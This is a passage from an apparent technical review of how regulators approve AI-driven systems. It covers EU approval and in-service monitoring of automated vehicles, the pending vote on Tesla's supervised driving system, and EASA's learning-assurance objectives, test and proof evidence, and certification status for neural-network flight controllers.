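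A supplier's test results in one car also don't automatically hold in another with weaker brakes or worse tyres. The British paper proposes sharing the requirements for the management system while still validating the driving system in vehicles.

### Approval and testing on public roads

Eriksson (2026) argues in *A Laboratory on the Road* that the EU's approval process never resolves the uncertainty about how automated vehicles will behave. He extends an existing account of why algorithms are hard to inspect to include the behaviour that emerges when a vehicle interacts with an open physical environment. He identifies three changes in how Europe regulates vehicles: the operational design domain (ODD) limits where the vehicle may drive, scenario tests examine the behaviour of the whole system rather than how its parts work, and testing continues after sale. In his view, the public become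 subjects in a laboratory that keeps expanding.

Regulators justify monitoring by arguing that a vehicle's safety has to be managed for as long as it is in use. UN News reports that the new rules require audited management systems covering the full life cycle. Monitoring can also find some faults much faster than a test programme. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive 200 kilometres a day, and an unknown fault causes a reportable event once every million kilometres. The fleet would have such an event every five days on average, and the manufacturer would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one within 15 days. If the fault caused an event only once every billion kilometres, the average wait would be almost 14 years. In both cases, other road users are exposed to the fault before anyone discovers it.

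Monitoring can start with warning signs instead of crashes. In one of the October 2026 papers, the European Commission reports a test of such signs on recordings of American drivers, which included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, meaning that it rated a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88.3% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832.

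Because crashes are rare, an indicator with a similar score could still produce mostly false flags. It might flag 80% of crashes and 20% of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in 10,000 ended in a crash, 100,000 stretches would produce 8 correct flags and about 20,000 false ones. A sudden rise in flags after a software update would still be useful information, but it would not show how many crashes to expect, especially since the recordings come from human drivers.

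Eriksson is right that approval leaves uncertainty unresolved, and the rarity of failures suggests that no approval process could avoid this. Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles would also have to be driven on public roads, among people who had not agreed to take part. Eriksson's criticism therefore does not show that regulators should have demanded certainty first, but it does make the conditions of the experiment important: how many vehicles a company may release at once, who sees the reports, and how quickly an authority can stop the vehicles. The EU regulation distinguishes the data that a manufacturer and others collect from the data that the manufacturer reports, so an authority may see only part of what the company knows.

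The criticism also has more force for controllers that change after approval. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed managing AI through company procedures for data, testing and updates, which would avoid reapproving every update. Manufacturers could then fix faults quickly, but retraining can make a controller worse, as it sometimes did with TaxiNet, and an authority that no longer examined each update would depend on the company to notice. Japan has asked whether end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does all the driving, need their own rules. It is concerned that their decisions are hard to inspect, their behaviour is hard to reproduce and the causes of their accidents are hard to find.

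### The European vote on Tesla's driver assistance

A driver must supervise Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which the company now calls Tesla Assisted Driving, so Regulation 185 does not apply to it. A separate UN regulation covers systems that assist with steering and speed. Its text on EUR-Lex has annexes on physical tests and on the credibility of virtual toolchains. As with driverless vehicles, an authority has to decide whether the manufacturer's test evidence is good enough.

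EU approval was still undecided on 1 December 2026. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, reported that member states might vote soon, possibly on 15 December. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) includes an image labelled as showing the system exceeding a speed limit. If the label is accurate, the image is a counterexample, like one found by falsification. It shows that the system can break a limit, but not how often, or whether the tested version was the one submitted for approval.

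The answer would have to come from records of how far the system drove, on which roads, with which software, and how often it went over the limit or the driver intervened. If those records are not public, people outside the approval process know that an authority approved the system, but not on what evidence. Critics then have to argue from individual incidents, while the manufacturer can quote a reassuring total that they cannot check. A million kilometres without a crash, for example, might include thousands of driver interventions or consist mostly of easy motorway driving.

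Companies have some legitimate reasons to keep test details secret. A published list of test scenarios would let developers train their controllers on it, and detailed logs can reveal trade secrets or where people have travelled. But a manufacturer could withhold both and still publish the software version, the number of runs or kilometres, the conditions, the definition of a failure and the number of failures. Researchers could then at least check whether the results support the claimed failure rate, and compare that rate with later reports from the road.

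## Presenting tests and formal proofs to aviation authorities

Aviation authorities also judge evidence that the developer produces, but they pay more attention to how the developer built the software. Because testing cannot demonstrate the very low failure rates expected of airliner software, they rely on development assurance, in which engineers write requirements, trace the software back to them and verify each one. The amount of work depends on the assurance level, which runs from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety.

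A trained network does not fit this scheme well, because no requirement explains why one of its weights is 0.74 and not 0.70. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* says that authorities must also assess the training data and how the developer validated the model.

### Learning assurance and means of compliance

EASA has tried to fill this gap with a concept called learning assurance. Its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, known as Concept Paper Issue 2 (March 2024), defines learning assurance as the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence in a trained system. The developer has to show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the system meets its requirements, generalizes to new data and is robust.

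*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes how EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean adapted the V-shaped process for ordinary software into a W-shaped one for neural networks. In the V-shaped process, engineers work down from requirements to code and back up through tests. The W adds a second dip for learning. The developer prepares the data, trains the network and verifies it, then converts it to run on the aircraft's computer and verifies it again.

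Issue 2 breaks this process into numbered objectives and often suggests an "anticipated means of compliance". An objective is what the developer has to show, and a means of compliance is a way to show it. For example, objective LM-12 requires a stable trained model, and the anticipated means is a set of test cases. EASA uses "anticipated" for methods it expects to accept but has not formally adopted.

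EASA uses "ODD" differently from the road-vehicle industry. It calls the conditions for the whole system the operational domain and reserves "ODD" for the conditions for the part that contains the network. This narrower ODD can include properties of the input, such as image brightness or blur from a vibrating camera.

### Which systems EASA will consider

Issue 2 covers two levels of AI. At Level 1, the system assists a person who takes every action, for instance by telling a pilot how far the aircraft is from the taxiway's centreline. At Level 2, it can steer by itself while the pilot supervises and can override it. Issue 2 does not cover Level 3, where the system has full authority.

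The limits on criticality matter more for flight controllers. EASA will at first accept networks trained on labelled examples only if they don't require assurance level A or B. Networks trained on unlabelled data may only be used at level D. Issue 2 leaves reinforcement learning to a later edition and excludes systems that keep learning in service.

Aviation standards sometimes allow a lower assurance level for a component if an independent one guards against its failure. EASA does not allow such reductions for items inside the AI/ML constituent, meaning the network and the conventional software and hardware that process its inputs and outputs. A controller whose errors could cause a crash would normally need level A or B, so EASA will not initially accept it, however good its test results are.

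### Where EASA expects tests and where it expects proofs

These are the objectives that bear most directly on testing and proof:

| Objective | What the developer has to show | Anticipated evidence |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04, LM-14 | A limit on how much worse the network does on new data | A statistical bound, checked on test data |
| LM-10 | The trained network meets its requirements | Tests based on the requirements |
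| LM-11 | Small changes in training do not upset the result | Analysis of changed training data, starting weights and settings |
| LM-12 | Small changes in the input do not upset the output | Test cases across the whole ODD |
| LM-13 | The network copes with adverse conditions | Test cases, with formal methods as a promising addition |
| LM-16 | Verification of the trained network is complete | Coverage of requirements and of all pairs of ODD parameters |
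| IMP-06 | Conversion has not harmed the network's properties | Specific methods, such as formal ones |
| IMP-09, IMP-10 | The converted network is still stable and robust | Test cases |
| IMP-11 | The network meets its requirements once installed | Tests on the target computer and with the connected systems |

Tests clearly play a larger role than formal proofs. The developer sets the acceptable levels for measures such as stability and robustness, because EASA considers that these levels generally depend on the use. An assessor therefore has to judge the target as well as the result, as with coverage targets for driving.

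### Limits on performance with new data

Objective LM-04 asks for a generalisation bound, a limit on the gap between the error rate during development and the error rate in operation. One approach uses the complexity of the network family, expressed as its VC dimension d. With N training examples and confidence 1 − δ, the gap is less than

√{[d ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)] / N}

Suppose d is 10,000 and the developer has a million training images. With 95% confidence, the gap is then below 23 percentage points, a bound that is useless for a runway detector. Lowering the bound to 1 point would take about 1.2 billion images. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of training data.

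The alternative is a bound from a separate test set, which does not depend on the network's complexity. A standard version for n independent test images is

√[ln(1/δ) / (2n)]

About 15,000 images are enough for an estimate within 1 percentage point at 95% confidence, provided they are drawn independently from the operational design domain (ODD). Consecutive frames from one landing are not independent. EASA also warns that retraining after disappointing test results may invalidate the test set, and the developer may need a new one.

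Even a good bound of this kind falls far short of the reliability an airliner needs. If misses were independent, a detector that misses the runway in 1% of images would miss it five times in a row with a probability of 1 in 10 billion. But a low sun or a shadow stays in view for many images, so one miss makes the next more likely. Cima and colleagues therefore also examine how to combine a network with software that tracks objects over time and how to detect inputs unlike the training data.

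### Stability and robustness

EASA expects test cases for both ordinary fluctuations, such as sensor noise, and adverse conditions, such as fog or snow. For stability, the cases should cover the whole operational design domain (ODD), including its edges and unusual points. For robustness, the developer should add cases outside the ODD and adversarial cases, which are inputs that do not follow from the requirements but might still disrupt the network.

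EASA calls formal methods promising for robustness, but notes that in current research they "appear to be limited to local evaluations". Each such evaluation covers only one image and small changes to it, like the proofs about image classifiers in the previous section.

EASA suggests using these methods to find adversarial inputs. One is mixed-integer linear programming, an optimisation method that can represent the two cases of each neuron exactly. This is close to falsification, but if the optimiser searches the whole permitted range and finds no adversarial input, this proves that none exists there, whereas an unsuccessful search in simulation proves very little.

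The guidance also suggests adding failing inputs to the training data, but in the TaxiNet experiments, training on failures did not always help.

### Proving that conversion preserved the network

Proofs have their strongest role after training, when the developer has to convert the network for the aircraft's computer, which may store numbers with less precision than the training computer. For IMP-06, EASA expects that specific methods, such as formal ones, will be necessary to show that the converted network has kept its properties.

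Suppose that a trained neuron computes max(0, 0.74x₁ − 0.52x₂), and conversion rounds the weights to 0.7 and 0.5. Both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Taking the maximum with zero cannot enlarge a difference, so the outputs before and after conversion differ by at most

0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06

If the tolerance is 0.1, the conversion passes for every input. Tests might miss the worst case, which occurs at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1.

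This task is better suited to proof than robustness is, because the developer has an exact reference to compare with and doesn't have to define mathematically what a runway looks like in fog. The calculation still gets harder in a large network, where rounding errors can grow from layer to layer. The proof also shows only that the converted network matches the trained one, so if the trained network mistakes a shadow for an edge of the taxiway, the converted one will too.

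Hardware can also cause differences. EASA notes that its existing guidance does not account for some features of graphics processors, such as complex interference between tasks and timing that can vary from run to run. IMP-07 therefore requires the developer to assess the differences between the computers used for training and those used for verification.

### All pairs of parameters

Under LM-16 and IMP-12, the developer should evaluate performance with "a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters". TaxiNet's six test parameters form 15 pairs, including time of day with type of cloud. Testing this pair exposes the shadow problem only if the developer chooses the right values. Tests at 6 am, noon and 6 pm under every type of cloud would cover the pair but miss the failures between 2 and 3 pm, since TaxiNet did very well at noon.

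The anticipated means of compliance does not say how many values to test for each parameter. It does ask separately that stability checks cover the whole ODD, which would give an assessor grounds to question such a coarse choice. (The earlier section on coverage explains why testing all pairs can still miss failures that need three particular values.)

### What simulation can contribute

EASA would ideally like the test set to consist of real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope. A runway detector tested only on simulated images, like the one Moss and colleagues studied, would fall short of this ideal. Surrogate models, which are networks that imitate a more detailed model, are an exception because the detailed model can supply all the test data. The ACAS Xu networks seem to qualify because they imitate a lookup table.

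Most objectives in the table concern single outputs, but a network can give acceptable outputs one at a time and still steer badly, as the zigzagging aircraft in the previous section showed. Tests of whole flights come later, when the developer verifies the complete system under conventional standards such as ED-79B/ARP4754B. Encounter simulations and adaptive stress testing belong at this stage, although the objectives above mention neither. A developer who wants credit for these tests should agree with EASA beforehand on which requirement they support.

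The guidance also shows which evidence a developer can keep after a change. If an approved taxiing system is moved to another airport, objectives LM-04 to LM-15 apply again, including those on stability and robustness. If only the onboard computer changes, EASA expects the training evidence to stay the same, but the developer has to repeat conversion and verification.

### What ForMuLA and MLEAP found

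In a project called ForMuLA, EASA and the equipment manufacturer Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on an industrial neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Ground crews use the estimate to plan maintenance. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* reports that formal methods, with supporting statistical techniques, provided concrete evidence about data quality, stability, robustness and intended behaviour. One intended behaviour might be that stronger vibration never lengthens the estimated life.

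This was an easier problem than flying an aircraft because the network runs on the ground and its estimate does not immediately change what it observes next, so there was no closed loop to verify. EASA still concluded that the tools needed further development before wider use, especially for networks with many inputs. The project is good evidence that proofs can meet some of the objectives for a particular kind of network, but weak evidence that they can for a camera-based controller.

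ForMuLA's results fed into MLEAP, a larger EU-funded project that EASA launched in May 2022 with Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. MLEAP studied generalisation, the completeness and representativeness of data, and robustness. Its clearest result in Issue 2 is that no single method can show that a data set is complete, so developers have to assess each case with several tools, usually with extensive expert judgment.

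One of those tools is principal component analysis, which compresses many measurements into two or three variables so the data can be plotted. An empty area in the plot may indicate missing conditions or conditions that never occur, such as snow at 30 °C. A two-dimensional plot can also hide gaps in the other dimensions. These limitations help explain why MLEAP still saw a need for experts.

Issue 2 left open the methods for generalisation and robustness, which MLEAP was expected to refine. The 2024 guidance therefore set no general numerical pass mark for either property.

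### DO-333 and the planned standard for machine learning

Since 2011, DO-333 has let developers of conventional software use formal analysis instead of testing for some verification objectives. It is the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. The analysis must be sound, meaning that it never declares a property true when it might be false. Developers must still run some tests on the real computer, because a proof about code does not show that the code works with the hardware.

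DO-333 suits requirements that engineers can state as a formula, such as the one for the hand-written braking rule in the first section. They have no such formula for "detect the runway," so DO-333 can help with the code that runs a network but does not solve the problem of specifying what the network should have learned.

A proof that replaces tests also depends on the tool that produced it. Under DO-178C, a developer has to qualify a tool if it replaces a verification step and nobody checks its output. Neural network verifiers have given wrong answers in the VNN-COMP competition, so an authority would have reason to insist on qualifying them.

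A joint working group of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been developing a process standard for machine learning, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The standard was unfinished when EASA published Issue 2, but the agency expected it to help complete the means of compliance. A developer gets no formal credit for following a draft, and even a published standard becomes a reliable route to approval only when the authority recognises it.

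### The American approach

The FAA has worked more from individual applications than from a long list of objectives. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance proposes an incremental approach that builds on experience with lower-risk uses. It also distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which change in service. Moss and colleagues built their evidence around one application, using their failure estimate for the runway detector to supplement the FAA certification work on the aircraft.

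The FAA can fit its demands to each aircraft, and it doesn't have to settle general questions before anyone has an answer. But agreements between an authority and one applicant are often confidential, so the next developer may not know what evidence was enough. EASA's list gives developers earlier warning, but current methods cannot meet several of its objectives for large networks.

In June 2026 the FAA and EASA agreed to work on harmonising their approval processes for advanced technologies. According to AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026), the plan includes faster integration of automated flight deck technologies. One agency may still not accept a proof or a simulation campaign that the other has accepted.

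### Guidance, proposals and binding rules

Issue 2 is not law, and EASA states that following it does not guarantee approval. The binding requirements come from existing aviation law and the certification basis that EASA sets for each design. Issue 2 can still affect a project, because EASA may refer to it in a certification review item, a document that records how the agency and an applicant will deal with an unusual issue.

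| Document | Kind | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 748/2012 on initial airworthiness | Binding rule | In force, with amendments for AI planned |
| EU AI Act | Binding law, with obligations that apply in stages | In force since August 2024 |
| Concept Paper Issue 2 | Guidance | Published in March 2024 |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 3 | Draft guidance | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
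| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Comments closed, responses awaited |
| DO-333 | Industry standard, accepted for conventional software | Published in 2011 |

EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. The notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA's plan for this rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, bases the work on Issue 2. The plan also includes acceptable means of compliance, which are normally optional, so an applicant may propose another way to meet the same requirement.

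The proposal is general and covers only systems that assist people or work with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal must adapt the framework to individual fields, including aircraft design. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* gave 2026 as the planned year for it. Until EASA and the European Commission complete these steps, the proposal does not change what a developer must legally show.

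Proposed Issue 3 matters more for learned controllers because it adds reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used to train many of them. It is the first edition to bring those controllers fully within the guidance. It also adds symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules) and Level 3 operations. EASA (2026) released it for comment on 3 June, and it remains a draft until EASA has dealt with the comments. Draft guidance on a technique does not permit its use in a critical function.

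### Whether a learned flight controller has been certified

No learned flight controller for a civil aircraft appears to have been certified on this kind of evidence. The nearest precedent, the collision-avoidance system ACAS X, looks up its advice in a fixed table. Researchers proposed neural networks for one version, ACAS Xu, but formal analysis found scenarios in which aircraft following the networks' advice would collide.

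Systems that only inform the pilot are closer to approval than those that control the aircraft. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, said an AI-based traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026. EASA would support such an approval with continuous safety assessment in service. Even if that certification has gone ahead, it would be a limited precedent for a controller. A pilot can look out of the window and ignore a false traffic warning, but a wrong steering command moves the aircraft before anyone has checked it.
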